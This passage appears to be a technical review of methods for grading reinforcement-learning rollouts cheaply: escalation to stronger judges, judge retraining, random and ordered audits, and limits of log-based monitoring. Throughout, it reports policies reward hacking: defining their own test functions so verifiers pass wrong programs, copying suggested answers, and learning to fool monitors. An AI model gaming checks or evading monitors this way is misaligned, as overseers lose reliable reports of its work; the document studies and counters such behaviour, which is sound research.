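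A developer therefore has to set the threshold on their own tasks. Li and colleagues found that about 100 labeled examples were enough if the developer allowed for sampling error. Choosing the cheapest threshold that looked acceptable on those examples carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be acceptable cut the risk to about 5%. Because the rollouts keep changing during a training run, the developer will need to recheck the threshold.

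### Errors that the cheap judge makes confidently

The main objection to escalation is that training may favor the errors that escalation can't catch. If the cheap judge wrongly approves a rollout with high confidence, the rollout gets its reward and never reaches the expensive judge. Training then reinforces the behavior that earned the reward, while escalation corrects the doubtful cases and makes them less rewarding.

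There are signs of this weakness before any training. Among pairs where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was. A policy can easily learn to write elaborately. Xu and colleagues' measure may work better as a policy drifts, since unfamiliar responses raise $u$, but it would still miss a trick that resembles the training data.

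In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested the objection. They used 300 steps of GRPO to train two policies, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to avoid harmful answers. Two reference judges that were not used in the reward then identified harmful responses. The researchers counted how many of these Jev had passed as safe with at least 93% confidence, because escalation would have missed them.

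They measured these accepted errors both as a share of harmful responses and as a share of all responses to harmful prompts. The first share can rise while the policy gets safer. In one run where the reward was Jev's probability that a response was safe, harmful responses fell from 10.3% to 3.0% of all responses to harmful prompts, and the confidently accepted ones fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. The accepted errors therefore rose from about 14% to 18% of harmful responses.

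The amount fell in all 11 runs with this kind of reward, and in seven of them it fell by more than chance would explain. But none of these runs escalated anything. The table compares them with runs that did escalate, and with runs that turned Jev's probability into a pass or fail. For two runs of each policy, it shows the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that were harmful and confidently accepted, in the first 50 steps and in the second half of training.

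| Reward | Llama, run 1 | Llama, run 2 | Qwen, run 1 | Qwen, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1.48 → 0.54 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 1.62 → 1.19 | 1.14 → 0.45 |
| Probability, with escalation | 1.58 → 2.59 | 1.65 → 2.27 | 1.46 → 0.80 | 1.29 → 1.25 |
| Pass or fail | 2.41 → 3.93 | 2.00 → 3.74 | – | – |

With pass-or-fail rewards, the policy moved into the judge's blind spot. With escalation, the Llama results point the same way and the Qwen results the opposite way, but none of the four changes is statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the objection applies to escalation.

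This was also a hard test for escalation because the second judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless responses in the doubtful range, and its verdicts entered the reward as 0 or 1. The Llama policies trained this way refused more harmless requests that looked risky. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly flagged 26% of the same responses, but nobody trained a policy with it as the second judge.

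The type of cheap judge matters too. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, confidently accepted harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run, as measured by one of the two reference judges. Most of the responses behind the rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user asked for. The other reference judge missed nearly all of them.

### Whether the expensive judge would have caught them

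Failing to escalate an error makes no difference if the expensive judge would have accepted it anyway. Lee and colleagues had people label 200 rollouts from late in training, including ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. Ten is a very small sample, and the two annotators never agreed that any of these responses was harmful, so the responses may be borderline.

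*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a larger comparison, found similar results. On the errors that Jev made most confidently when marking rubric criteria, three inexpensive language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The vendors' higher-priced models repeated the errors. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, escalating from Jev to one of the inexpensive judges beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. Some of these errors may be differences in how people and models use a rating scale, since the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

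A better judge corrects far more errors on questions that the judge has to work out, such as maths and logic. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 hard questions that Jev got wrong. But Jev was usually unsure about these questions. Across all the main tests, Jev was 100% confident on 2,332 items, and the two judges were both right or both wrong on all but two of them.

These results suggest that escalation works almost as well as using the expensive judge throughout, at least at the start of a run, but this may not hold later. In Scale AI's experiment, GPT-4o-mini accepted more answers that stronger judges rejected as training went on. A policy could learn to write such answers in a form that the cheap judge accepts with high confidence, so they wouldn't be escalated.

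### Retraining the judge during the run

Retraining can correct the cheap judge's confident errors, because the developer doesn't rely on that judge to choose which rollouts go to the expensive one. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested retraining on tasks where quality is a matter of expert opinion. In the main experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, and another copy of it served as the cheap judge. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert, writing a detailed critique of a story before scoring it out of 100.

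The process works as follows:

1. The expert grades stories from the untrained policy, and the judge learns to reproduce its critiques and scores.
2. The policy trains against the judge for several hundred steps.
3. Training pauses while the expert grades fresh stories from the current policy.
4. The judge trains on the new critiques and scores, and the policy resumes from where it stopped.

Training directly on about 100,000 expert gradings raised the policy's score by 39 points. Using the small judge without retraining it achieved only 8% of that gain. The table shows how much of the gain was recovered with three amounts of expert feedback. The share that the expert graded in each round is based on the 64 rollouts used in each training step.

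| First batch of gradings | Gradings per later round | Training steps per round | Share of rollouts graded | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 20% | 100% |
| 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 14% | about 80% |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 5% | about 80% |

These shares are similar to the 7–18% of pairs that Xu and colleagues escalated. The first batch adds to the cost, and it can't be very small, because training the judge on too few gradings initially made it agree with the expert less than before.

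In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan AI safety experiments, with Opus 4.5 as the expert. Retraining the cheap judge recovered the whole gain with a tenth of the gradings.

Ye and Benton also tried a cheaper update, which used the expert's feedback to rewrite the judge's prompt without changing the judge's weights. This recovered at most 35% of the gain in either experiment. In the story experiment, the first rewrite helped but later ones added little. Most of the expert's gradings were used to choose between prompts and to check whether the policy had begun to exploit the judge.

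### Why written feedback lasted longer than scores

In one version of the story experiment, the judge was trained only to predict the expert's scores. It had as many gradings as the most expensive setting in the table, but the policy's expert score was falling within 200 steps of every update. Each update restored the judge's agreement with the expert on current stories, but further training quickly destroyed it. The judge trained on the critiques stayed reliable through rounds of 800 steps.

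The likely reason is that a score carries little information about what earned it. If the expert gives a story 62, the judge can match that number using length, vocabulary or any other feature that happens to correlate with quality in the sample, and the policy can then exploit that feature. A critique of a clichéd ending gives the judge a specific flaw to look for, including in stories unlike those it has seen.

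However, the comparison changed two things at once, because the score-only judge also gave its number immediately, while the other wrote an assessment first. Two other results suggest that the content of the feedback matters apart from whether the judge writes an assessment first. When Ye and Benton gave the judge only the expert's critiques to learn from, it did as well as with both critiques and scores. In the study from Meta and Yale, a judge that reasoned before grading but had learned only from scores still led to reward hacking.

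This makes the explanation worth paying for if you are a developer. An expensive judge that reasons before its verdict often already produces an explanation, and storing it costs almost nothing.

### Whether repeated retraining keeps helping

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the cycle four times with much smaller models. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true preferences. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 tasks. Most settings had eight runs, so the results are less likely to be due to chance than Ye and Benton's, which came from one or two runs per method.

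The policy exploited the reward model less after each round, but the improvement mostly leveled off after three. Some exploitation remained after the fourth round under all settings. Retraining the reward model on all the comparisons collected worked clearly better than using only the latest ones. Much of this advantage probably came from having more data, because a mixture of old and new comparisons of the same size as the latest batch did only slightly better than that batch alone.

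Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it couldn't recover from earlier exploitation, even with an improved reward model. Ye and Benton also found exploitation hard to reverse, but they were able to continue from the latest policy if the judge had stayed reliable during the round. A developer can save checkpoints often and go back to one from before the expert's scores began to fall, which costs less than starting over.

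Ye and Benton also trained new policies from scratch with the judges from different rounds. Policies trained with the second- and third-round judges recovered the full gain without further updates to the judge, but those trained with the first-round judge didn't. A developer may therefore be able to reuse a retrained judge in later runs on the same task and spread its cost over them.

Pausing also leaves GPUs idle while the expensive judge runs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a way to update the reward without pausing. A separate language model looks for recurring tricks in highly rewarded rollouts and writes a penalty criterion for each. A judge checks rollouts against these criteria, starting with the next batch. This avoids retraining the reward model, but it adds a judge call for every rollout.

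### Which errors each method can fix

Escalation suits tasks where the cheap judge can flag the hard cases, such as a long calculation it can't follow. It works from the first training step, and the only training data it needs is a few labels to set the threshold. Retraining suits runs where the policy's rollouts have drifted from those the judge was trained on.

A developer can find out which problem they have by sending a few hundred accepted rollouts, chosen at random from the current policy, to the expensive judge. If the cheap judge was unsure about most of those the expensive judge rejects, a stricter threshold for accepting rollouts without escalation will catch them. If it was confident, the developer needs to retrain it or run random audits that penalize the policy for the failures they find. If people find failures that the expensive judge also accepts, neither escalating to that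 judge nor retraining on its verdicts will help.

When a developer combines the two methods, some of the expensive verdicts used to retrain the cheap judge should come from a random sample, even though most of these will only confirm the cheap judge's grades. Xu and colleagues suggest retraining on the escalated cases as a next step, since the developer has already paid for those verdicts. But those cases leave out everything the cheap judge was confident about, so retraining on them alone would miss its confident errors. When Ye and Benton chose examples for the judge's prompt, picking those on which its grades varied most worked no better than picking at random.

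## Auditing a sample of accepted rollouts

In an audit, an expensive judge or verifier checks a rollout that the cheap one has already accepted. Unlike escalation, audits can catch the errors that a cheap judge makes confidently. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a cheap verifier's own feedback cannot, in general, reveal which accepted rollouts are wrong, so some outside check is necessary. The reward that the developer gives a rollout when it fails its audit matters as much as the number of audits.

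### What an accepted error earns

Suppose an accepted rollout earns a reward of $a$ and an honest failure, which the cheap verifier rejects, earns $b$. The developer audits each accepted rollout with probability $p$, and an error that the audit catches earns $c$ instead of $a$. On average, an accepted error then earns

$$a - p(a - c)$$

Setting $c = b$ treats a caught error like any other failure, but the average reward for cheating then stays above $b$ unless the developer audits every accepted rollout, so a policy that can't solve a task still gains by cheating. A harsher penalty, $c = 2b - a$, puts a caught error as far below an honest failure as an accepted rollout is above it. Cheating then earns less on average than failing honestly only if $p$ exceeds one half.

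*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested audits on a policy that writes programs for LeetCode problems, with $a = 3.5$ and $b = 0.5$. At an audit rate of 0.33 and with the harsher penalty of −2.5, an accepted error gets an average reward of about 1.5, so under random audits at that rate, cheating still gets a higher reward than failing.

The policy writes its program and also defines its own test function, which the cheap verifier runs in place of the real tests. This trick doesn't change the reward for a correct program, which passes the audit and earns 3.5 either way, so the right comparison is with honest failure. A wrong program earns 0.5 without the trick and about 1.5 with it.

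This arithmetic is a simplification because GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group. Suppose all the accepted rollouts in a group are errors, and the developer audits either the whole group or none of it. If the caught errors earn less than $b$, the audit reverses every advantage in the group. A larger penalty barely changes the advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows with the penalty. With random audits, the errors' average advantage is $1 - 2p$ times its value without audits, so it stays positive until $p$ reaches one half, however large the penalty.

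In Li and colleagues' runs with a penalty of −11.5 and an audit rate of 0.4, an accepted error earned −2.5 on average, far less than an honest failure. Auditing random groups still did not suppress cheating in either run. Auditing random individual rollouts with the same penalty suppressed it in one run, but in the other the share of accepted errors rose to 13.7%.

### Starting with the groups that have few accepted rollouts

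The developer doesn't have to choose groups at random. In a group of $K$ rollouts of which the cheap verifier accepts $k$, each accepted rollout has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

if the rest all earn $b$. With sixteen rollouts, this is 3.75 for a lone accepted rollout, 0.97 for each of eight and 0.56 for each of twelve. (Li and colleagues divide by $K-1$ when they compute the standard deviation, which is why the first figure is slightly below the 3.9 given earlier for a lone pass.) An audit that catches an error reverses its advantage, so it has almost seven times as much effect on a lone accepted error as on one of twelve.

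Li and colleagues therefore sort the groups in each batch by the number of accepted rollouts. They audit every accepted rollout in the group with the fewest, then move on to the next group, up to a limit of a fraction $p$ of the accepted rollouts in the batch. If auditing the whole next group would exceed the limit, they audit it with a probability that makes the expected total number of audits equal the limit.

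The table shows a batch of four groups in the worst case, where every accepted rollout is an error. There are 24 accepted rollouts, so an audit rate of one third means eight audits. Each entry after the first column is the sum of the errors' advantages in that group, and a positive sum means that training reinforces the errors.

| Accepted rollouts in the group | No audits | Random groups | Fewest accepted first |
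|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 1.3 | −3.8 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 2.0 | −6.0 |
| 8 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Total | 24.3 | 8.1 | −3.1 |

After auditing the first two groups, the developer has four audits left for a group that needs eight, so it audits that group half the time. The group's sum is zero on average. The group of twelve gets no audits, so its errors keep their full reward. The total is still negative, whereas spreading the same number of audits at random leaves it positive.

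The order works best if errors are at least as common among accepted rollouts in groups with few accepted rollouts as in groups with many. This is likely, because few rollouts pass on hard tasks, and the policy has more incentive to cheat on those tasks. In the first five steps of training, 55–63% of the audits in Li and colleagues' ordered runs caught an error, compared with 44–46% when they chose groups at random.

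They also proved that this order leaves the lowest total of any design that audits whole groups, chooses them only by their number of accepted rollouts and applies one fixed penalty. The proof assumes that an audit is worth no more in a group with more accepted rollouts than in one with fewer. They checked 72 combinations of rollouts, penalty and audit rate, and the order was the best or very nearly the best such design in all of them.

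### Results in training

Li and colleagues used two environments, LeetCode and Countdown-Code. For LeetCode, they trained Qwen3-4B on sixteen problems per step with sixteen rollouts each, and audited by running the real tests. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-3B has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The policy writes both the solution and the test. When it cheats, it usually replaces the target in its solution with the value of its expression. The audit checks the expression against the original numbers and target.

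All runs lasted 40 steps and began from policies that had already learned to cheat, with accepted errors making up about a quarter of rollouts. The table gives the LeetCode results for the last ten steps as percentages of all rollouts. The ranges cover three runs, and the first row comes from a single run.

| Audits | Reward for a caught error | Accepted errors | Rollouts that contain the trick | Correct programs |
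|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4 | 98.3 | 37.0 |
| One third, random rollouts | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8 | 90.9–93.0 | 29.1–40.4 |
| One third, random groups | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7 | 83.7–94.5 | 32.6–43.4 |
| One third, fewest accepted first | −2.5 | 0.0–0.2 | 0.1–0.4 | 34.2–41.8 |
| All | 0.5 | 1.4–21.1 | 1.8–43.0 | 32.5–40.8 |
| All | −2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0–0.1 | 35.2–43.9 |

Auditing the groups with the fewest accepted rollouts first ended the cheating within about ten steps. It took roughly 1,350 audits per run, compared with 2,580 when groups were chosen at random. Both designs audited a third of the accepted rollouts, but fewer rollouts were accepted once the cheating stopped. In Countdown-Code, with an audit rate of 0.28, one run that audited random groups ended with 50.1% accepted errors, compared with 0.1% for fewest-first auditing.

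On LeetCode problems held out from training, the policies from the ordered audits solved about as many as those from the random audits, but they cheated on at most 0.3% of their answers, compared with 49–62% for the random audits. The benefit was that failures were visible instead of being hidden by cheating. In Countdown-Code, skill improved too, with 5.3 percentage points more held-out problems solved.

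The penalty for caught errors mattered as much as the order in which groups were audited. Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest accepted rollouts at each step. When caught errors received a reward of 0.5, accepted errors ended at 46.4%, no better than the 42.5% with eight random groups. Accepted errors fell to 0.04% when the reward was −2.5 and the groups were chosen by the same rule. At 0.5, a caught error earns the same reward as a failure, so if a group contains only errors and failures and the audit catches every error, the group has no effect on the policy, while errors in other groups are still reinforced.

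Even when every accepted rollout was audited and caught cheats received a reward of 0.5, up to 43% of rollouts still contained the trick. An honest failure also earns 0.5, so training doesn't discourage attempts to cheat. Correct programs that contain the trick still earn the full 3.5, which probably helps it persist.

### How many audits are enough

At an audit rate of 0.1, the ordered audits failed on LeetCode, with accepted errors at 40% and 45% in two runs. At 0.2, they succeeded in both runs, with accepted errors at most 0.3%, and needed about 60% as many audits as at 0.33. In the four-group example, a rate of 0.1 allows 2.4 audits, and the errors' total advantage stays at about +11 because the few groups the developer audits can't outweigh the rest.

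A heavier penalty didn't make up for too few audits. With a penalty of −11.5 and an audit rate of 0.1, accepted errors fell to 2% by about step 18 but rose to 10% by step 40. When Li and colleagues continued the run, accepted errors reached 45% within ten steps. Another run at the same audit rate succeeded by multiplying the change each audit made to its group's advantages by 3.1. Accepted errors fell to 0.04% with a third of the audits used at a rate of 0.33, but this was a single run.

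Audits work better when they start early. Ordered audits at a rate of 0.2 left accepted errors at 31% when they started from the step-120 checkpoint of the unaudited LeetCode run instead of the step-80 one. As cheating spreads, more of it occurs in groups where the cheap verifier accepts nearly everything, and ordered audits check those groups last.

Li and colleagues also tried to predict from the starting policy whether an audit design would work. They sampled rollouts for about 1,000 tasks, labeled the accepted ones with the expensive verifier, and computed the total advantage the errors would have under the planned audits. If the total was negative, they predicted that cheating would die out. These predictions were right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 whose predictions they had recorded in advance. The other three ended between their thresholds for success and failure.

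Only the sign of the total was informative. A more elaborate rule, which could audit part of a group, produced a more negative total than the simple order but ended with 48% accepted errors, compared with 31% for the simple order. A developer can use the test to rule out an audit rate that is too low, but not to fine-tune the design.

### Giving each audit more weight

Statisticians often deal with a small sample by letting each sampled item stand for the ones they didn't sample. For audits, this means dividing the correction by the probability of the audit, a method called inverse-propensity weighting. A caught error then earns

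$$a + \frac{c - a}{p}$$

and an accepted error earns $c$ on average, just as it would if the developer audited everything. In Countdown-Code, where $a = 1.2$, $c = -0.8$ and $p = 0.28$, a caught error earns about −5.9.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation undoes this. Suppose a group of eight has four accepted errors and four honest failures that earn 0.2 each. If the audits catch one error, its reward of −5.9 lowers the group's mean and raises the standard deviation to about 2.4. The caught error gets an advantage of −2.42, the three uncaught errors get +0.59 each, and the honest failures get only +0.17 each. Training then reinforces the uncaught errors more than the honest failures. A larger penalty would hardly help, because no advantage in a group of eight can fall below −2.47.

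Li and colleagues averaged the errors' total advantage in this group over the possible numbers of errors caught by audits, then divided it by the group's size. The result is +0.468 without audits, −0.468 if the developer audits everything, and +0.016 with weighted audits. On average, then, weighted audits nearly cancel the reinforcement of errors but don't discourage them. In training with weighted audits, accepted errors ended at 19.1% when advantages were divided by the standard deviation and at 0.8% when they were not, with one run of each.

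Weighting has a second drawback even without that division. In Countdown-Code, policies trained with weighted audits had solve rates on held-out problems 6 to 12 percentage points lower than those trained with ordered audits at about the same cost. Li and colleagues also tried a method from Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman that audits whole groups at random and divides the change in each audited group's advantages, rather than its rewards, by the audit probability. Policies trained with this method had solve rates 8 to 11.5 points lower.

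Both methods aim to produce, on average, the same update as a full audit. That aim isn't what lowers accuracy, because a full audit came within about two points of the ordered audits. The more likely cause is that individual updates fall far from the correct average. In the group of eight above, the second method gives each error an advantage of +0.94 if the developer doesn't audit the group and −5.7 if they do.

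In one run, Li and colleagues made audits more likely in groups with few accepted rollouts, which recovered 6.8 of the 8 points. But to set those probabilities they used 5,250 labels from the expensive verifier, in addition to the run's 1,498 audits. On LeetCode, the advantage-based method caused no detectable loss of accuracy, though held-out accuracy there hardly changed even when cheating was widespread.

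Moya and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and use audits to correct the policy's update. They estimate which change to the policy would make the audited errors less likely, then remove any part of that change that would affect how often the verifier accepts. They tested this on a digit-replacement task with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of answers were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

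The method did badly when Li and colleagues adapted it to Countdown-Code, where accepted errors rose to 65%. They had to change it because the original made the policy collapse within one step, so this isn't a fair test of the original. The digit task may also have been unusually favorable. Each prompt contained a wrong answer with the right last two digits, and copying it was the obvious way to cheat, so a small sample of audits could show how to correct nearly all the errors.

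### When checking 5% was enough

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the judge was the only source of reward. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of adding a small share of exact checks to a flawed reward. The policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had to solve arithmetic problems with one to three operations. Each prompt included a classmate's suggested answer, which was right 30% of the time. Half of the flawed reward came from a probe's estimate of whether the policy's answer was correct, and the other half was a bonus for agreeing with the classmate.

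With the cheap reward alone, accuracy peaked at 0.818 and then fell to 0.318, because the policy had learned to copy the classmate nearly every time. Wang then used a program to check a random 5% of answers, about 1,300 of the 25,600 in a run. The cheap reward scored answers without accepting or rejecting them, so the sample was drawn from all answers rather than only accepted ones. The table shows four ways of using these checks.

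| Reward | Final accuracy with 5% checked | Final accuracy with 20% checked |
|---|---|---|
| True result where checked, cheap reward elsewhere | 0.320 | 0.448 |
| True result divided by the share checked, zero elsewhere | 0.975 | 0.969 |
| Cheap reward plus a weighted correction where checked | 0.965 | 0.986 |
| The same, after recalibrating the cheap reward and checking doubtful answers more often | 0.981 | 0.983 |

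Checking every answer gave 0.982. Replacing the cheap reward with the true result wherever it was available hardly helped. For example, suppose the probe scores a wrong answer copied from the suggestion at 0.2 and a correct answer that differs from it at 0.8. With the bonus for agreement, their cheap rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. Replacing 5% of these rewards with the true results of 0 and 1 changes the averages to 0.57 and 0.43, so copying still gets the higher reward.

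The weighted correction in the third row is

$$R = \tilde{Y} + \frac{V\,(Y - \tilde{Y})}{\rho}$$

where $\tilde{Y}$ is the cheap reward, $Y$ is the true result, $\rho$ is the share of answers checked, and $V$ is 1 for a checked answer and 0 otherwise. The copied answer earns 0.6 when nobody checks it and −11.4 when the program does. Over many answers, this averages exactly zero, its true value.

The version in the second row ignores the probe's reward and learns only from the 5% of answers that the program checked, yet surprisingly it ended about as accurate as the others. The probe's reward mainly made learning faster. Averaged over the whole run, accuracy was 0.901 without it, 0.938 with it, and 0.949 with the recalibrated version. But Wang needed 4,096 checked answers to train the probe, three times as many as the run itself used.

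Weighting didn't reduce accuracy here as it did in Countdown-Code. One reason is that Wang's training algorithm compares each reward with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The task was also easier, since the untrained policy already got about 80% of the sums right. And that policy hadn't learned to copy when training began, while Li and colleagues started with one that was already cheating. For a developer who uses standard GRPO, or who discovers cheating partway through a run, 5% may not be enough.

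### What the audits cost

In Sun and colleagues' example of a computer-use run, the small judge grades all 51,200 rollouts for $68. If it accepts half of them and the developer audits 30% of those with GPT-5.5, the 7,680 audits cost about $340 at about 4.5 cents each. The total is then about $410, compared with $2,300 for grading everything with GPT-5.5. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the auditor, the total would be about $670, compared with Sun and colleagues' estimate of about $4,000 for grading everything with Opus 4.8.

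Auditing costs more if the policy learns to cheat, because the small judge then accepts more rollouts. If the judge accepted 90% of them throughout the run, the same audit rate would require 13,800 audits and cost about $620. That is still far less than the cost of full grading, but a developer should budget for it.

Testing the design beforehand costs extra. With sixteen rollouts per task and half of them accepted, labeling the accepted rollouts for 1,000 tasks would take 8,000 audits, more than the run itself would take. Labeling them for 100 tasks would cost about $36, but nobody has tested whether the prediction is reliable with so few tasks.

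The ordered audits may also slow training. The developer can't sort the groups until the small judge has graded the whole batch, so the expensive judge starts late, and the policy's GPUs may have to wait for it.

### When the auditor makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the auditor is always right. Li and colleagues' auditors were programs and were nearly always right, but they were also cheap enough to run on everything. An expensive judge is less reliable. On the hard sessions in OSReward, GPT-5.5 and Opus each catch about 70% of failures and accept about 70% of successes.

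If an audit has a 70% chance of catching an error, the effect on the error's average reward is the same as auditing less often with perfect audits. At an audit rate of $p = 0.3$, the effective rate is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If a pass earns 1, a fail earns 0, and a caught error earns −1, an accepted error earns 0.58 on average, compared with 0.40 if audits caught every error. Under random audits, cheating earns less than failing only if the audit rate exceeds 71%, compared with 50% for perfect audits.

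The auditor also penalizes some good work. If it wrongly fails 30% of the real successes it checks, a success earns 0.82 on average instead of 1, and the difference in reward that audits create between a success and an accepted error falls from 0.60 to 0.24.

The number of penalties that fall on good work depends on how common errors are. Suppose the policy succeeds half the time and the small judge is OS-Shepherd-9B, with the error rates Sun and colleagues measured on the full set. About 14% of the rollouts the judge accepts would then be errors. The table shows the expected results of 7,680 random audits, which would cover about 1,070 errors and 6,610 successes.

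| Auditor | Errors caught | Successes penalized | Share of penalties on good work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1,070 | 0 | 0% |
| Right on 70% of both | 750 | 1,980 | 73% |
| Right on 70% of errors and 92% of successes | 750 | 530 | 41% |

The last row is probably the most realistic. Sun and colleagues' figures imply that nearly all the failures OS-Shepherd-9B accepts are hard ones, which GPT-5.5 judges correctly about 70% of the time. Most successes are easier, and GPT-5.5 accepts 92% of successes on the full set.

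As the audits reduce errors, a larger share of the penalties falls on successful rollouts. If errors fall to 2% of accepted rollouts, the same auditor would catch about 110 errors and penalize about 600 successes, so 85% of the penalties would be wrong. The developer could then lower the audit rate, or have a person or a judge with tools recheck a sample of the rollouts that failed the audit. Another judge of the same kind would be less useful because it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

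Auditing the groups with the fewest accepted rollouts makes false alarms more harmful. A lone success among sixteen rollouts is often a real solution to a hard problem, and a false alarm changes its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75. If the auditor wrongly fails 30% of such rollouts, their average advantage falls to 1.5. A milder penalty doesn't help under standard GRPO, because any reward below $b$ gives a lone rollout the same −3.75. Setting $c = b$ would make the advantage zero, but that setting didn't stop the cheating in the LeetCode runs. The developer could make a milder penalty have a milder effect by dropping the division by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues found that ordered audits in Countdown-Code still worked without that division, but they didn't test an auditor that makes mistakes.

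As with other graders, an auditor's mistakes do more harm if they follow a pattern. If the auditor always misses one kind of cheating, rollouts that cheat that way receive the full reward even when the developer audits every rollout.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared random and patterned monitor mistakes in the LeetCode environment they had built. They trained Qwen3-4B with monitors that checked every rollout for cheating and lowered the reward of any they flagged. Some monitors were simulated by randomly flipping the true label in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. The others were a real judge and a probe.

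With the 90% accurate simulated monitor, they estimate that cheating earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. These figures are consistent with a penalty of 3 points and an honest success rate of 35%. By the same calculation, cheating would earn 1.4 under a 70% accurate monitor, and an honest attempt would earn only 0.65 because the monitor would wrongly flag so many honest attempts. Even so, the simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Most runs with the real monitors ended in reward hacking.

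The policies had learned to cheat in ways the real monitors missed. Among the cheating rollouts, the share with an explanation after the code rose from 5% in unmonitored runs to 29% in runs with the judge, and the share that printed labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. In the three runs where Wong and colleagues measured it, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30–34% on the same rollouts, so if a developer switches auditors partway through a run, the policy may already be able to fool the new one.

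## Measuring the gap while the run is under way

A policy can learn to exploit what its judge misses, so a measurement of the judge made before training can go out of date. A developer needs to know how many of the policy's incorrect rollouts the judge is accepting now. The run's logs contain every rollout and grade, but the developer can't work out that number from them without outside information about which rollouts are correct.

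### Why the logs are not enough

Moya and colleagues proved this for a run with one fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and possibly some wrong ones. They assume the logs contain every prompt, response and verdict, and even the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients.

Suppose two runs start from the same weights and use the same random choices, but every accepted response is correct in one run while some are wrong in the other. At each step, the policy samples the same response in both runs, the verifier gives the same verdict, and the algorithm makes the same update. None of this depends on whether the response is really correct, so the logs stay identical to the end.

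A monitor that reads only these logs must raise its alarm equally often in both runs, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Even if some accepted responses are known to be wrong, the monitor can't reliably identify them. For any accepted response, there is a possible set of correct answers that fits the logs and makes the monitor wrong about that response at least half the time. Adjusting training based on the logs alone also can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses, because the logs would be the same if the correct and incorrect responses were swapped.

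These results rule out guarantees that hold regardless of what counts as correct. Reading logs may still be useful, because someone who knows that a program shouldn't overwrite its own tests is already using outside information.

### When accepted errors spread

Moya and colleagues also worked out when the problem gets worse. Let $q$ be the hacked share, meaning the share of accepted responses that are errors. For correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses, let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the policy's weights would have to move to make each group more likely. If training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate, the hacked share grows exactly when

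$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ because errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share. The first term can have either sign, and it is positive when a change that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors errors over correct responses. This could happen if correct responses tend to be confident and accepted errors are even more confident. In the simplest case, with one task and one possible response of each kind, the hacked share grows whenever the error is already more likely than the correct response.

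Work can improve even as the hacked share grows, if the acceptance rate rises fast enough to make up for it. In a simulated task, correctness kept improving when errors started at 10% of accepted responses. At 30% it improved and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. This is a reason to measure early, while the share is still small.

### What audits add to the update

An audit supplies the missing information. For the audit-based correction of Moya and colleagues, let $\nabla p_H$ be the direction that makes accepted errors more likely, estimated from the audited responses, and let $g$ be the reward gradient. The correction is

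$$u = -\lambda\left(\nabla p_H - \frac{g\cdot\nabla p_H}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction $u$, which the developer adds to the ordinary update. Because $u$ is at right angles to $g$, it doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate is currently rising. Each accepted response is either correct or an error, so any probability the correction takes from errors goes to correct responses.

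Errors decline only if $\lambda$ is large enough to outweigh the incentive the reward gives the policy to make them. The guarantee also assumes that the audits cover the errors the policy produces and that the verifier never rejects correct work. If audits are sampled at random, inverse-propensity weighting gives the right direction on average, but a small sample makes each correction noisy, so a single one may point the wrong way.

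### Regrading a fixed set of tasks

The most direct way to measure the gap during a run is to have a reference judge regrade the policy's current answers to a fixed set of tasks. Mahmoud and colleagues did this every 25 steps, using their panel of three judges and 300 held-out tasks per subject.

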